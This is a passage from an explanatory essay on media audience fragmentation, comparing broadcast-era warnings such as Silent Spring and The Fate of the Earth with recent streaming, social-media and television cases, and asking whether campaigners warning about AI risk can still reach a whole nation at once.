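# Audience fragmentation and whether a single national media moment is still possible

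## How one broadcast or magazine reached the nation, 1962 to 1983

Audience fragmentation is the spread of a population's attention over many outlets, so that each holds a smaller share. In the United States of the 1960s and 1970s, three television networks and a few large magazines held most of the national audience. Streaming services, partisan outlets, individual creators and feeds that software personalizes for each user now divide that audience. This is a practical problem for anyone trying to warn a whole country, including people who warn about existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some of them think the shared audience is gone, and others think national moments still happen. They also disagree about whether to win over many small audiences one by one or go to decision-makers first. These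 disagreements rest on assumptions about how warnings used to spread. The obvious cases for checking those assumptions are Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), on pesticides, and Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), on nuclear war.

A national media moment is a message or event that reaches a large share of a country within days, across its main social and political groups, so that people know others have seen it too. This requires reach (the number or share of people exposed at least once), simultaneity, and mutual awareness, which is a weaker form of what theorists call common knowledge. A book that ends up in ten million homes over a decade has reach but lacks simultaneity and mutual awareness. If ten million people watch a video alone on the same evening, each unaware of the others, only mutual awareness is missing.

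Fragmentation differs from audience segregation, which is a lack of overlap between audiences. Consider two countries, each with 100 people and two outlets, A and B, that are used by 50 people each. In the first country, nobody uses both outlets. In the second, 25 people use both, 25 use only A, 25 use only B and 25 use neither. The two countries are equally fragmented because each outlet reaches half the population in both. But audience duplication, the share of the population that uses both outlets, is zero in the first country and 25 percent in the second.

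If one outlet carries a warning, 50 people see it in either country. If both carry it, it reaches all 100 people in the segregated country but only 75 in the other. Segregation does harm when the outlets pick different stories, because nobody sees both and so nobody can pass news from one audience to the other. *The diminishing state of shared reality on US television news* (Hosseinmardi, Wolken and colleagues, 2023) accounts for this by defining people as sharing a reality if they watch the same source, or if they watch different sources that choose and frame topics alike.

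### Three networks and a rack of magazines

In *Post-Broadcast Democracy*, the political scientist Markus Prior describes an American household around 1970 that had half a dozen channels, some barely watchable, and kept its television on for six hours a day. Two-thirds of households had only one set, and changing the channel meant crossing the room. The three networks, ABC, CBS and NBC, together with their local affiliates, took 80 percent of all viewing. In the early evening, three-quarters of the people who had a television on were watching a network newscast.

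Walter Cronkite of CBS was the best known of the newsreaders. Hosseinmardi and colleagues put his weekday audience in the 1970s at an estimated 27 to 29 million, or roughly one in seven of a population of about 200 million. That was far short of the whole nation, but his news was national because the other two newscasts were so similar. According to the *Columbia Journalism Review*, a viewer's choice among the three depended mostly on which local station was on when the news started, and on whether the viewer liked Cronkite better than Chet Huntley of NBC. Producers worried about whether their selection of stories would match the next morning's *New York Times*.

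In print, the Associated Press and United Press International, the two big news agencies, supplied the same national stories to local dailies across the country. Then there were the magazines. NW Ayer's *Classified Lists* (1962), a directory for advertisers, gives these circulations:

| Publication | Circulation, 1962 |
|---|---|
| *Reader's Digest* | 13,076,565 |
| *Parade* (Sunday newspaper supplement) | 9,845,886 |
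| *Life* | 6,931,049 |
| *Look* | 6,611,681 |
| *Saturday Evening Post* | 6,531,229 |
| *Newsweek* | 1,529,440 |
| *Ebony* | 639,930 |
| *The New Yorker* | 432,953 |

Korn Ferry's *The End of Life* puts *Life* magazine's circulation at 8.5 million copies a week at its peak in the late 1960s, with an estimated readership of around 40 million. That works out to nearly five readers per copy, because people shared copies.

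The networks' dominance outlasted the mass magazines because advertisers wanted television. *Another Look* (1970), a magazine report on the trade, found that *Look* was cutting its circulation from 7.75 million to 6.5 million, had stopped seeking renewals from rural readers, and was concentrating on the 60 most profitable city markets. The *Saturday Evening Post* had already folded. A full-page color advertisement in *Life* cost $64,200, about the price of a minute of television time during a professional football game, and the weekly *Life* closed in December 1972. Carson and Schell therefore published in rather different media systems, though accounts of the "broadcast era" tend to treat them as one.

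### Viewers who had not come for the news

Prior does not think the audience figures show that the country was keen on public affairs. In a passage Kling quotes in *Media and Political Engagement*, Prior puts the three newscasts' combined share at almost 90 percent and describes it with a borrowed phrase, "politics by default".

Prior's account starts from the economist Anthony Downs, who in 1957 described people picking up political facts as a by-product of doing something else. Downs's example was the moviegoer who came for the feature and had to sit through a newsreel first. Many theaters did not offer the film without the newsreel, and coming late meant risking a bad seat. Prior adds that newsreels rarely dealt with politics, so this audience may not have learned much. He calls such arrangements inefficient, in that people get political information because they cannot find exactly the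 entertainment they want when they want it.

In the broadcast era, people decided to watch television first and then looked for a program, settling on what the television executive Paul Klein called the least objectionable one. The networks all ran news at the dinner hour and again after prime time, so viewers who did not want news at those hours had to turn the set off, and most did not. *News vs. Entertainment* (Prior, 2005) cites a survey from the early 1970s in which 40 percent of respondents reported watching programs because they came on the channel that was already on, or because someone else wanted to see them. Researchers call seeing news without looking for it incidental exposure. Even bored viewers remember some of what they see, so the evening news taught a little politics to people who would never have bought a newspaper to learn about it.

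Prior compared people who had different amounts of media choice in 2002 and 2003, since nobody can test how a hundred channels would have changed audiences in 1970. He surveyed 2,358 Americans, had them rank ten kinds of program, and scored each person from 0 (news is the favorite) to 5 (dislikes news). Only 5 percent put news first. About a year later he questioned 1,650 of them again and measured their political knowledge, controlling for what each had known the first time. Among people with neither cable nor a home internet connection, each step toward entertainment was associated with a difference of only about 0.03 points on the knowledge scale. Among people with both, each step was associated with a drop of about 0.42 points.

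The theory predicts this pattern, and the near-zero figure for people with little choice is the part relevant to the 1960s. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. The cable part of the estimate (-0.23, with a standard error of 0.14) barely passes a one-sided significance test. The 19 percent of respondents still without cable or satellite in 2002 are also an imperfect stand-in for the whole country in 1970, because by 2002 most people who wanted more channels had them.

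If Prior is right, the old audience was especially useful to anyone with a warning because it included people who would never have looked for one.

### *Silent Spring*, June 1962 to June 1963

Carson's book first reached a smaller audience through *The New Yorker*, which published the first of three excerpts on June 16, 1962. The magazine had a circulation of 432,953, or about one copy for every 430 Americans. If each copy had as many readers as a copy of *Life*, a generous assumption, about two million people could have seen the excerpts, or about 1 percent of the population. Macmillan, in a textbook account of magazines, classes *The New Yorker* among elite titles for highly educated and often urban readers.

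Newspapers then spread the story. Five weeks after the first excerpt, and two months before the book was published on September 27, the *New York Times* ran a headline saying that "Silent Spring" had become a "noisy summer". Bill Moyers Journal's *Rachel Carson* puts advance sales at 40,000 copies, with another 150,000 going to the Book-of-the-Month Club, which mailed a chosen title to its members. The book then spent 31 weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list, according to Middlebury College's *Silent Spring by Rachel Carson (1962)*. When a reporter asked President Kennedy whether the government would look into the long-term effects of pesticides, he replied that it already was, and mentioned "Miss Carson's book".

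CBS broadcast "The Silent Spring of Rachel Carson" in April 1963, almost ten months after the first excerpt from *Silent Spring* appeared. About 15 million people watched, the largest audience Carson's argument ever had at one time. That was around 8 percent of the country, or half the audience Cronkite would later draw on an ordinary weeknight. Kennedy's Science Advisory Committee published its report on pesticides in May, and Carson testified before a Senate subcommittee on June 4.

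In *What a Book Can Do*, a history of the publication of *Silent Spring*, Murphy finds that the debate spread through all the print and electronic media of the time. She also argues that it mattered that *Silent Spring* came out as a book, even though the magazine had already printed much of the argument. The sequence fits her claim. The excerpts started the debate, but a magazine issue is off the newsstand in a week, and people could still buy the book and argue over it the following spring.

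Several scares had also primed Carson's readers, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Power of a Book*. Scientists in St. Louis had found strontium 90, a radioactive product of nuclear tests, in baby teeth. Just before Thanksgiving in 1959, a cabinet secretary announced that a weed killer had contaminated some of the cranberry crop, and growers suffered huge losses. In 1962, as *Silent Spring* was coming out, newspapers were full of stories about Frances Kelsey, the federal drug reviewer who had kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects, off the American market.

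### *The Fate of the Earth*, 1982

Twenty years later, *The New Yorker* was again the starting point, publishing Schell's three articles on February 1, 8 and 15, 1982. Its circulation had hardly changed. In 1985 *Time* reported that it was 500,000 and had been fairly steady for five years, and the Los Angeles Times' *New Publisher Shatters Tradition* describes a decade of stagnation at about that level. Because the population had grown, this came to about one copy for every 460 people.

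By late March, *Time* was calling Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* one of the most talked-about books of the year, though the hardcover was not due until April and the magazine misprinted the title as "The Fate of the World." The book entered the hardcover bestseller list on May 9, peaked at number three and stayed for 18 weeks, according to The Bestseller Observatory's *The Fate of the Earth*. Global Governance Forum's *Jonathan Schell* reports that Senator Alan Cranston of California publicly accepted Schell's thesis that all-out nuclear war could end the human race. The same profile says two Russian guests at a Moscow meeting in 1993 recalled that the Soviet Central Committee had the book translated and circulated one hundred numbered, top-secret copies among the leadership. That recollection is second-hand and may not be accurate.

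Schell's influence is harder to judge than Carson's because a movement was already under way. Its central demand was a freeze, an agreement by both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Voters in three Massachusetts state senate districts had approved one in November 1980, and organizers had opened a national clearinghouse in December 1981, two months before the articles. In March 1982 *Time* reported that a freeze resolution in Congress had the support of 22 senators and 150 representatives. Schell's 2014 *New York Times* obituary, as quoted by the Global Governance Forum, said he was widely credited with helping to rally ordinary citizens to disarmament. McMahan (1982), writing that July in *The End of the Future*, gave most of the credit to the Reagan administration, whose bellicose talk had frightened people, but described the articles as a considerable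 inspiration. The dates support McMahan's account, since the public was already frightened and partly organized when the articles appeared.

### Whether "one broadcast" fits

Neither case meets the full definition, because neither argument reached its whole audience at once. Carson's took ten months to get from a small magazine to national television, and Schell's was well known in print before any network film took up the subject. Both eventually reached a wide audience, and many people probably knew that others were reading them, since they could learn this from a bestseller list or a presidential remark. The occasions that did meet the definition were mostly events that everybody knew were coming. Prior reports that roughly 60 percent of households watched the Kennedy–Nixon debates of 1960, and that 84 percent watched coverage of the congressional election returns in 1966. The major exception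 among warnings is *The Day After*, a 1983 ABC film about nuclear war that reportedly drew 100 million viewers and that the LI Herald describes as largely inspired by Schell's book.

Other outlets relayed Carson's and Schell's work to a wider public. In *Requiem for mass media*, the media scholar Amanda Lotz estimates that about 30 percent of the population watched a typical hit program of the period, but that perhaps 60 to 70 percent knew about it, because newspapers, radio and morning shows all covered the same few things. She puts a question mark after the second figure. Word of a book could spread the same way. There were few outlets, and their editors watched one another closely, so a story that one took seriously soon appeared in the others. On this reading, small circulation was no great handicap for *The New Yorker*, provided that the right people subscribed.

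### Who could not get in

The same arrangement excluded a great deal. A few dozen people in New York chose the evening news, and they checked their choices against a newspaper in the same city. Networks aimed for the least objectionable program, so they had little reason to air anything that might make viewers switch off. Lotz thinks the equivalent in news was a series of forgettable stories that gave viewers the illusion of being informed. Advertisers also had influence, as the case of *Look*'s rural subscribers shows.

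High circulation was not enough to bring a magazine into the national mainstream. In 1962, *Ebony* sold almost 50 percent more copies than *The New Yorker*, and *Jet*, its weekly companion, sold 370,968. NW Ayer's compilers marked both titles "Negro" and listed black publications in a separate section after the general magazines. Network producers probably did not read either magazine as closely as they read the *Times*.

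People remember Carson and Schell because their warnings worked. Most warnings fared more like the freeze proposal. Randall Forsberg, a doctoral student in arms control at M.I.T., wrote it in 1979 to be simple and appeal widely, and published it in April 1980 as a booklet, *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. The country still had three networks and a captive audience for the evening news, but *Time* reports that the booklet "attracted scant attention" until the Massachusetts vote that November.

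## The case that the shared national audience is gone

Carson and Schell reached the country without one great broadcast because a few outlets held most of the national audience and their editors followed one another's choices. People who think the shared audience is gone argue that neither condition still holds. No outlet now draws enough people at one time to reach the country by itself. Viewers who find public affairs dull can skip the evening news because something they like better is always on. A warning can still reach millions, but it takes weeks, and most of those it reaches were already paying attention. If this is right, appearing on a network program lost most of its value to campaigners some time ago.

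### Viewing by the month

Much of the evidence comes from *The Gauge*, a monthly breakdown of American television viewing by the measurement company Nielsen. It divides all the time that people aged two and over spend using a television set among streaming, cable, broadcast and a remainder. The remainder is mainly unmeasured sources, video games and discs (Nielsen, *The Gauge*, 2026).

*YouTube gains record 15.8% of US TV time in Nielsen's August Gauge* (Rijo, 2026) reports the shares for the five weeks to August 30, 2026, which Nielsen published on October 22. These are the last shares calculated with the current method, so later months will not be fully comparable. In the table below, the May 2026 column comes from Nielsen (2026), the July column from Nielsen's *TV Usage Kicks Usual Summer Slowdown, Fueled by World Cup and Streaming* (2026), and the May 2025 column from the trade site PPC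 Land (2026).

| Share of US television viewing time | May 2025 | May 2026 | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming, including YouTube | 44.8% | 48.6% | 49.0% | 49.6% |
| Cable | 24.1% | 20.4% | 18.7% | 18.9% |
| Broadcast | 20.1% | 19.2% | 19.5% | 17.5% |
| YouTube alone | 12.5% | 13.8% | 14.2% | 15.8% |

Month-to-month changes are mostly seasonal. Broadcast's share fell two points in August because the soccer World Cup had ended. Streaming's share rose even though people streamed 3.2 percent less, because total viewing fell faster. Comparing the same month in consecutive years is safer. From one May to the next, cable lost 3.7 points and broadcast only 0.9. Fortune (2025) reported that May 2025 was the first month in which Americans spent more time on streaming than on broadcast and cable combined.

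In 1970, ABC, CBS and NBC took 80 percent of viewing. Nielsen ranks companies by all the viewing they distribute, whether over the air, by cable or by streaming. In May 2026 the top four were YouTube (13.8 percent), Disney (10.0), NBCUniversal together with its former cable channels (8.4) and Netflix (8.0). Their combined share was 40.2 percent, about half of what the three networks had in 1970. All four offer an on-demand library, either alongside a schedule or instead of one.

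Some people in the trade distrust these numbers. In MediaPost's *Why Nielsen Keeps Publishing 'The Gouge'* (2026), the columnist Joe Mandese calls them "bogus" and accuses Nielsen of knowingly exaggerating streaming's lead. Nielsen itself warns that The Gauge does not reflect the ratings it supplies for selling advertising. The Desk (2025), another trade outlet, has stopped counting YouTube in its streaming total and includes only services that make and distribute programs much as networks do. Subtracting YouTube from the August figure leaves streaming at 33.8 percent, less than the 36.4 percent for broadcast and cable combined. Whether streaming has overtaken television therefore depends partly on what counts as television. The case that the shared audience is gone does not depend on the answer, because even if Nielsen were understating broadcast by five points, all broadcast stations together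 would have less than a quarter of viewing.

### Why YouTube's share is not one audience

Nielsen calculates YouTube's 15.8 percent by adding up the time people spend on the platform, so the figure measures total use rather than how many people saw any one video. A broadcast network sends out one program at a time. In 1970, everyone watching a CBS station during the network news was watching Cronkite. Two people who have YouTube on at the same minute are almost certainly watching different videos, which they chose themselves or an algorithmic feed picked for them.

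The total covers only viewing on television sets, so it leaves out people watching on their phones. It also leaves out the live channels that subscribers watch through YouTube TV, because Nielsen credits those to broadcast and cable. YouTube's audience includes the older viewers the networks have been counting on. Rijo reports that YouTube viewing among adults aged 50 and over rose 9 percent in August, while the return to school held back viewing among children.

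Share of viewing time also does not measure reach. Suppose ten people each watch television for ten hours a week. If all ten spend one hour on the same broadcast, it has 10 percent of viewing time and reaches everyone. If one person spends all ten hours on a single channel and the other nine never watch it, that channel also has 10 percent of viewing time but reaches only one person in ten. The Gauge would show the same share in both cases, so it cannot by itself prove that the shared audience is gone.

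Figures for single programs are better evidence. The most-watched broadcast of May 2026 was the Kentucky Derby, with over 18 million viewers, followed by a deciding basketball playoff game with over 12 million. The Derby reached about one American in 19, while Cronkite reached one in seven on an ordinary weeknight. May has few big events, and the World Cup final in July drew a record audience, so a program can still draw more than 18 million. But nearly all the programs at the top of these lists are sports, which leave no room to discuss a public issue such as pesticides.

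A campaign could instead buy an advertisement during the race, but that would reach only part of the audience. Nielsen's *Major Live Sports Events Bolster Broadcast* (2026) reports that 71.5 percent of television viewing in the second quarter of 2026 was on services or channels that carry advertising. Paid airtime cannot reach the other 28.5 percent of viewing, although many of the same people will watch something with advertisements at another time.

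Television news has also fragmented along political lines. Fortune reported that in June 2025 the conservative cable channel Fox News had more weeknight prime-time viewers than ABC, CBS, NBC or the Fox entertainment network. A guest who wants the biggest regular evening audience on American television may have to accept an audience that leans heavily to one political side.

### Where people say they get news

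Nielsen measures all viewing, most of which is not news. For news, the broadest source is an annual online survey by the Reuters Institute, a research center for journalism at Oxford. The Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) draws on 97,520 respondents in 48 markets, about 2,000 in each, selected to match the population by age, gender and region. Respondents report from memory what news they used, and people who are never online cannot take part. The Institute treats a change of two percentage points or less as too small to be meaningful.

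In the United States, 56 percent of respondents use social media and video networks for news, compared with 45 percent for television and 45 percent for news organizations' own websites and apps, according to the Reuters Institute. A year earlier, the three figures were 54, 50 and 48, according to the BBC's *Social media now main source of news in US, research suggests*. Social media's two-point gain is small enough to be noise, but television lost five points and news sites lost three. The pattern is the same across the Institute's 48 markets, where social media and video networks took first place in 2026 with 54 percent, ahead of television (52) and news sites and apps (51). Since 2020, in what the Institute calls "more of a drift rather than a shift", television has lost 13 points and news sites 12, while use of the platforms has stayed roughly level.

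Many people who stop watching television news do not seem to replace it with anything. The share of respondents who get news only from social media and video networks has risen from 6 to 12 percent since 2020. The Institute thinks many of them are in effect withdrawing from news and relying on what they happen to see while online for other reasons.

News sources differ widely by age. Worldwide, 52 percent of people aged 18 to 24 say they mainly get their news from social media, video networks or AI chatbots, 32 points ahead of the next most popular source. Television is still the main source for people aged 45 and above. Many young people never had their parents' news habits. Among 18-to-24-year-olds who had not read a newspaper in the past week, 56 percent had never read one regularly. Among those who had not watched television news in the past week, the figure was 21 percent, so most had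 once watched it every week.

Interest in news has fallen too. Across 46 markets, the share of people who call themselves very or extremely interested fell from 59 percent in 2021 to just under 46 percent in 2026. The Institute also groups people by how often they follow the news and how interested they are in it. Its "casual users", who typically see news once a week and have little or no interest in it, grew from 16 to 25 percent of respondents. The mix of these groups changed least in North America, so the global averages probably overstate the change in the United States.

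The pessimists claim more about news avoidance than the data support. The Reuters Institute's *United States* page reports that 45 percent of Americans sometimes or often avoid the news, up three points in a year. Respondents were asked whether they actively try to avoid news "these days", and a person who skips the bulletin after a bad week will answer yes without having escaped news altogether. Most users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok say they see news there while doing something else, which is incidental exposure much like that of Prior's bored viewers. But the viewers of 1970 were all shown much the same half hour, while a feed may show one user an item about a war and another an item about a celebrity divorce. The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that people can now avoid any particular story quite easily.

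People who do tune in are also harder to convince. Only 25 percent of Americans say they trust the news most of the time, the lowest figure since the Institute began asking in 2015. Among those on the political right, the figure is 15 percent. Trust in both Fox News and CBS News fell by ten points within a year. Local television and local newspapers remain the most trusted, but no local station can deliver a warning to the whole country.

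### A president's speech and a canceled show

Presidential addresses to Congress allow a cleaner comparison than monthly shares, because the format has hardly changed and the big networks still carry them live. About 67 million people watched Bill Clinton's first, in February 1993, by Nielsen's count. Donald Trump's address of March 2025, which also opened a term, drew about 36.6 million. As a share of the population, the audience fell from roughly 26 percent to 11 percent. Neither address was formally a State of the Union, but the networks treat such speeches the same way.

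This is strong evidence about broadcasts, because nine people in ten did not watch a speaker whom nearly every American can name, even with weeks of notice and coverage on many channels at once. It is weaker evidence about what people knew the next day, since the count leaves out anyone who only saw clips or read about the speech.

Writers on culture use a broader term, "monoculture", for what they think has gone. They mean the programs, songs and famous people that most of a country recognizes, including people who dislike them. The end of *The Late Show* on CBS in May 2026 is a typical example. A late-night host jokes about the day's events to a general audience, and the jokes only work if the audience has already heard about those events. When a major network's late-night show ends, it can seem that this general audience no longer exists.

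The cancellation of Stephen Colbert's program is poor evidence about how Americans divide their attention if politics helped to end it. CBS announced the decision in mid-2025 and gave financial reasons, which would fit a shrinking audience. But the Reuters Institute's account of the year puts it in a political context. CBS's owner, Paramount, had paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump while waiting for federal approval of a sale, and Colbert had mocked the payment as a "big fat bribe."

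### From small outlets to no shared story

According to this argument, people who warn about AI risk can no longer reach a large part of the country in one evening, as a network program could in the 1970s. Apart from a few sports events, no program on any outlet now regularly draws such a large share of the public. A campaign that saves its effort for one big interview or documentary is therefore counting on an audience that no single appearance can now reach.

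Campaigners can largely no longer book a shared national audience. One still forms on rare occasions, but campaigners cannot arrange them. This is less of a loss than it sounds, because *Silent Spring* was already a bestseller before CBS covered it.

A story could reach the whole country even if every outlet had a small audience. For example, 20 outlets, each with a separate 5 percent of the population, would reach everyone if they all led with the same story on the same day. A story's reach depends on the size of each outlet's audience, how many outlets carry the story, and how much their audiences overlap. Viewing shares and lists of news sources don't measure the last two.

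In late March 2026, the Institute polled Americans about how they were following the war in Iran. People under 35 were more than twice as likely as those over 35 to name social media and video networks as the best way to keep up, while those over 35 were twice as likely to name television. The share of people under 35 who were not following the war at all was about the same as the share who relied mainly on news websites and apps. The two age groups had hardly any outlets in common, but the story had reached most people in both.

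Pessimists can answer that outlets are becoming less able to spread each other's stories. Carson's excerpts spread because newspapers had the staff to cover them and readers who would see the coverage. In 2026 the *Washington Post* announced layoffs of a third of its newsroom, including the technology reporter who covered Amazon. According to the analytics company Chartbeat, Google searches sent 38 percent less traffic to American news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier. With fewer reporters and fewer readers arriving by chance, a serious article in a small magazine is less likely to reach a national audience.

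That reply has force, but some stories still reach a national audience. In September 2025 ABC suspended another late-night host, Jimmy Kimmel, after the head of the federal broadcasting regulator threatened action against the network, then reinstated him after a public outcry. Many of the people who objected had probably not watched his show in years. But outlets of every kind will cover an event, such as a war or a comedian's suspension, without being persuaded to. Editors, hosts and creators have to choose to cover a warning about something that has not happened yet, and there are now far more of them to persuade than the few dozen people in New York who once picked the evening news.

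## The case that national media moments still happen

People who think national moments still happen accept most of the audience figures and agree that no outlet can reach the whole country on an ordinary evening. They argue that such moments have become rarer and now form differently, when one outlet starts a story and hundreds of others pick it up because their own audiences are already talking about it. Lotz regards nearly all media use today as small-scale but accepts that something still occasionally becomes inescapable across the "gated communities" in which most people now live.

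The examples in this argument fall into four kinds: scheduled events, such as championship games and royal funerals; sudden shocks, such as attacks and disasters; hit dramas or films that become public issues; and campaigns that build over months, often around a book. A campaigner needs to know who can start each kind, which often matters more than how many people watch.

### Scheduled events and sudden shocks

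The biggest scheduled event in the United States is the Super Bowl, the championship game of American football. The game of February 8, 2026 had an average audience of 125.6 million, according to Newsday (2026), or about 37 percent of the population. Nielsen first announced 124.9 million, then added 700,000 after finding that a supplier had not collected data properly. The record, 127.7 million, dates from 2025, but the two years are not strictly comparable because 2026 was the first Super Bowl that Nielsen counted with its current method, according to StreamTV Insider's *Super Bowl LX attracts 125M viewers* (2026).

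The Super Bowl is fully a national media moment, but a warning can reach its audience only as an advertisement, which costs about $8 million for thirty seconds. Lotz guesses that in the 2020s only professional football, major championships and a few blockbuster films could become known to more than half of Americans. She says this is intuition, and she is discussing only entertainment, whereas a war would easily become known to that many people.

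*Media Events* (1992), by Daniel Dayan and Elihu Katz, sets out a theory of the more solemn scheduled broadcasts. Their inspiration was Anwar Sadat's 1977 visit to Jerusalem, when the Egyptian president offered Israel peace in exchange for the territory it had taken ten years earlier. Live television followed almost every moment of his three days there. Dayan and Katz sorted these events into contests (a World Cup, a presidential debate), conquests (the moon landing, Sadat's journey) and coronations (weddings, funerals and commemorations). In all three, organizers script the event in advance, and television interrupts its normal schedule to carry it live. The audience is huge and feels obliged to watch. Commentators speak with reverence, and the occasion draws society together, usually in a spirit of reconciliation. The event fails unless organizers, broadcasters and audience all agree that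 it deserves this treatment.

Fifteen years later, Katz and Liebes (2007) argued in *‘No More Peace!’* that disaster, terror and war had upstaged these ceremonies. Channels had multiplied and no longer joined forces for national celebrations. Viewers had grown cynical about governments and the media, and had seen too many historic handshakes come to nothing. Cameras had become mobile enough to go live from almost anywhere. Broadcasters had once covered most catastrophes in bulletins, followed by calmer analysis, but now they canceled their schedules and stayed with the story for hours or days, which Liebes called a disaster marathon.

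The two kinds of broadcast also differ in who controls them. Broadcasters produce a ceremony with an establishment body, such as the International Olympic Committee or a royal family, but they produce coverage of a terrorist attack, in effect, with the attackers. Katz and Liebes describe natural disasters as "collusions between broadcasters and God".

Media attention to shocks is selective. Katz and Liebes note that the world's broadcasters left their schedules for the Asian tsunami of 2004 while all but ignoring starvation and disease elsewhere. Attention also fades when shocks recur. During the second Palestinian uprising, Israeli television cut back its marathon coverage as attacks became frequent, and people began to experience them as routine, rather like car accidents. Scholars disagree about how marathon coverage affects governments. Liebes thinks it pushes them into hasty action,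 while Douglas Kellner thinks it gives some of them a pretext for what they already wanted to do.

The 2007 article argues from examples, does not count broadcasts, and acknowledges that it cannot establish whether major disasters have become more frequent. Contests, at least, have not faded the way it predicted. The Super Bowl, a contest in the theory's sense, drew its two largest recorded audiences in the last two games. The shrinking audience for presidential addresses suggests that the article's account fits solemn political ceremony much better.

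### *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*

The favorite recent example of an entertainment hit is a British drama about sub-postmasters, the people who run most of the country's local post offices. ITV, a commercial channel with public-service obligations, broadcast it on four nights from January 1, 2024. From 1999 the Post Office had given sub-postmasters a computer system called Horizon, which wrongly recorded money as missing. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of them. *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill*, a briefing for the House of Lords (Evennett, 2024), gives the government's estimate of 983 convictions, including cases that other authorities brought.

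The first night was a success but hardly a national event. The Knowledge's *Mr Bates vs The Post Office hits 13.5m* (2024) puts the overnight audience at 3.6 million, against the slot's usual 2.6 million. The BBC's *Post Office drama finale seen by more than 10 million* (2024) gives a seven-day average of 9.75 million per episode, with 10.32 million for the last. After 28 days, ITV counted 13.5 million viewers for the first episode on all devices, or about one person in five. Roughly three-quarters of them watched after the first night, presumably because people around them were discussing the program. Unlike Cronkite's viewers, who had to watch at the hour of the broadcast, ITV's audience grew over days while newspapers and politicians publicized the program.

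On January 10, six days after the last episode, the government promised a law to quash the convictions. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act became law on May 24, less than five months after the first episode. Parliament had never before overturned convictions in this way.

Much of the progress in the sub-postmasters' case came before the drama aired. Male (2024), in *2024*, a review of the year's television for the British Film Institute, lists a public inquiry among the drama's results, but the inquiry began in September 2020. Sub-postmasters had campaigned as a group since 2009. They won a High Court judgment against the Post Office in 2019, and the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions at once in 2021. By the time of the broadcast, the Post Office and the government had set up several compensation schemes and an advisory board to oversee them.

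Kevin Hollinrake, the minister responsible, went through much of this list when the House of Commons first debated the bill. Parallel Parliament's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill Debate* (2024) also records his claim that work on overturning convictions faster had begun some months before the drama, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. His Labour opponent, Jonathan Reynolds, accepted that ministers had been acting, but replied that the January promise would have been impossible without the public consent that the drama created. Reynolds said the estimate at the time was that clearing the cases by the ordinary route would take 10 to 15 years.

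The two accounts are compatible. Redress was already under way, and the drama gave ministers the support they needed to deliver it faster, by a constitutionally awkward route. Nobody in the debate disputed that the drama also prompted 1,200 more people to come forward with claims, after years of official schemes had failed to bring them in.

### *Adolescence*

Netflix released *Adolescence* on March 13, 2025. In its four episodes, police arrest a 13-year-old boy for murdering a girl from his school, and his parents slowly learn what he has been absorbing online. About 6.5 million people in Britain watched the first episode within a week, and it became the first streaming program to top the country's weekly television ratings. Prime Minister Keir Starmer told Parliament that he was watching it with his teenage children. On March 31 he met its makers at Downing Street and backed Netflix's plan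 to let every secondary school show it for free.

The series set off weeks of argument about boys, phones and misogyny, but little new policy followed that spring. Jack Thorne, one of its two writers, wanted much tighter limits on children's use of phones and social media. Starmer refused to ban phones in schools by law because, he said, nearly all schools already restricted them, and a survey by the Children's Commissioner for England soon found that nine in ten secondary schools did. The debate was also older than the series. Parents had founded a national campaign, Smartphone Free Childhood, in early 2024, and the Commons had debated a bill on safer phones for children the week before the release. New duties on platforms to protect children took effect in July 2025, but under an act that Parliament had passed in 2023.

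In January 2026, ten months after *Adolescence* was released, the government announced a consultation on barring under-16s from social media, and the House of Lords voted for a ban. Australia's age limit had just come into force and was probably the more direct cause. *Adolescence* is good evidence that a streaming service can get a whole country talking about the same program, but it is much weaker evidence than the Post Office drama that such talk leads to laws.

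### *The Anxious Generation*

In *The Anxious Generation*, published in March 2024, the American social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that smartphones replaced play in children's lives between about 2010 and 2015, and that this caused a rise in anxiety and depression among teenagers. He proposed four rules: no smartphones before high school, no social media before 16, no phones during the school day, and more unsupervised play. The book topped the *New York Times* bestseller list. Some researchers rejected its central claim. In a *Nature* review, the psychologist Candice Odgers objected that studies mostly find correlations, which could arise because unhappy teenagers use social media more.

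Phone bans in schools spread quickly after that, and by the end of 2025 more than thirty American states had adopted laws or policies restricting phones in schools. But France had banned them in 2018, and Florida had passed a statewide rule against using them in class in 2023. The day before Haidt's book came out, Florida's governor signed a law barring children under 14 from holding social media accounts. Haidt joined a movement that was already winning and gave it a common vocabulary and a short list of demands.

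His influence is easiest to trace in Australia. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, says his wife read the book and told him he had better do something about it. In 2024 he asked a former chief justice, Robert French, to work out how a state could set an age limit. French reported in September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a national law within days. Parliament passed it at the end of November, eight months after the book came out, and the limit of 16 took effect on December 10, 2025. Other pressure was also building, including a campaign by Rupert Murdoch's Australian newspapers, so Australia might have acted anyway. The story about the premier's wife also comes from a politician explaining his own initiative.

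Haidt's book was not strictly a national media moment, because its audience formed over months. Much like *Silent Spring*, it became a bestseller, received a great deal of secondary coverage and gained the support of a few officials. Malinauskas heard about it from one reader at home, and most of the voters who later approved of the age limit had probably never opened it.

### From a YouTuber to the vice president

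One recent American case moved much faster. Nick Shirley, then 23, began by making prank videos and turned to politics in 2023. In October 2025 he sat at a White House roundtable with the president and other conservative influencers. The day after Christmas he posted a 42-minute video on X and YouTube of his visits to Minneapolis day care centers run by people of Somali descent. The centers appeared empty, and he accused them of taking public money for children who did not exist. MPR News' *What to know about Nick Shirley, the YouTuber alleging daycare fraud* (2025) reports that Vice President JD Vance reposted the video the next day. Elon Musk, who owns X, also promoted it.

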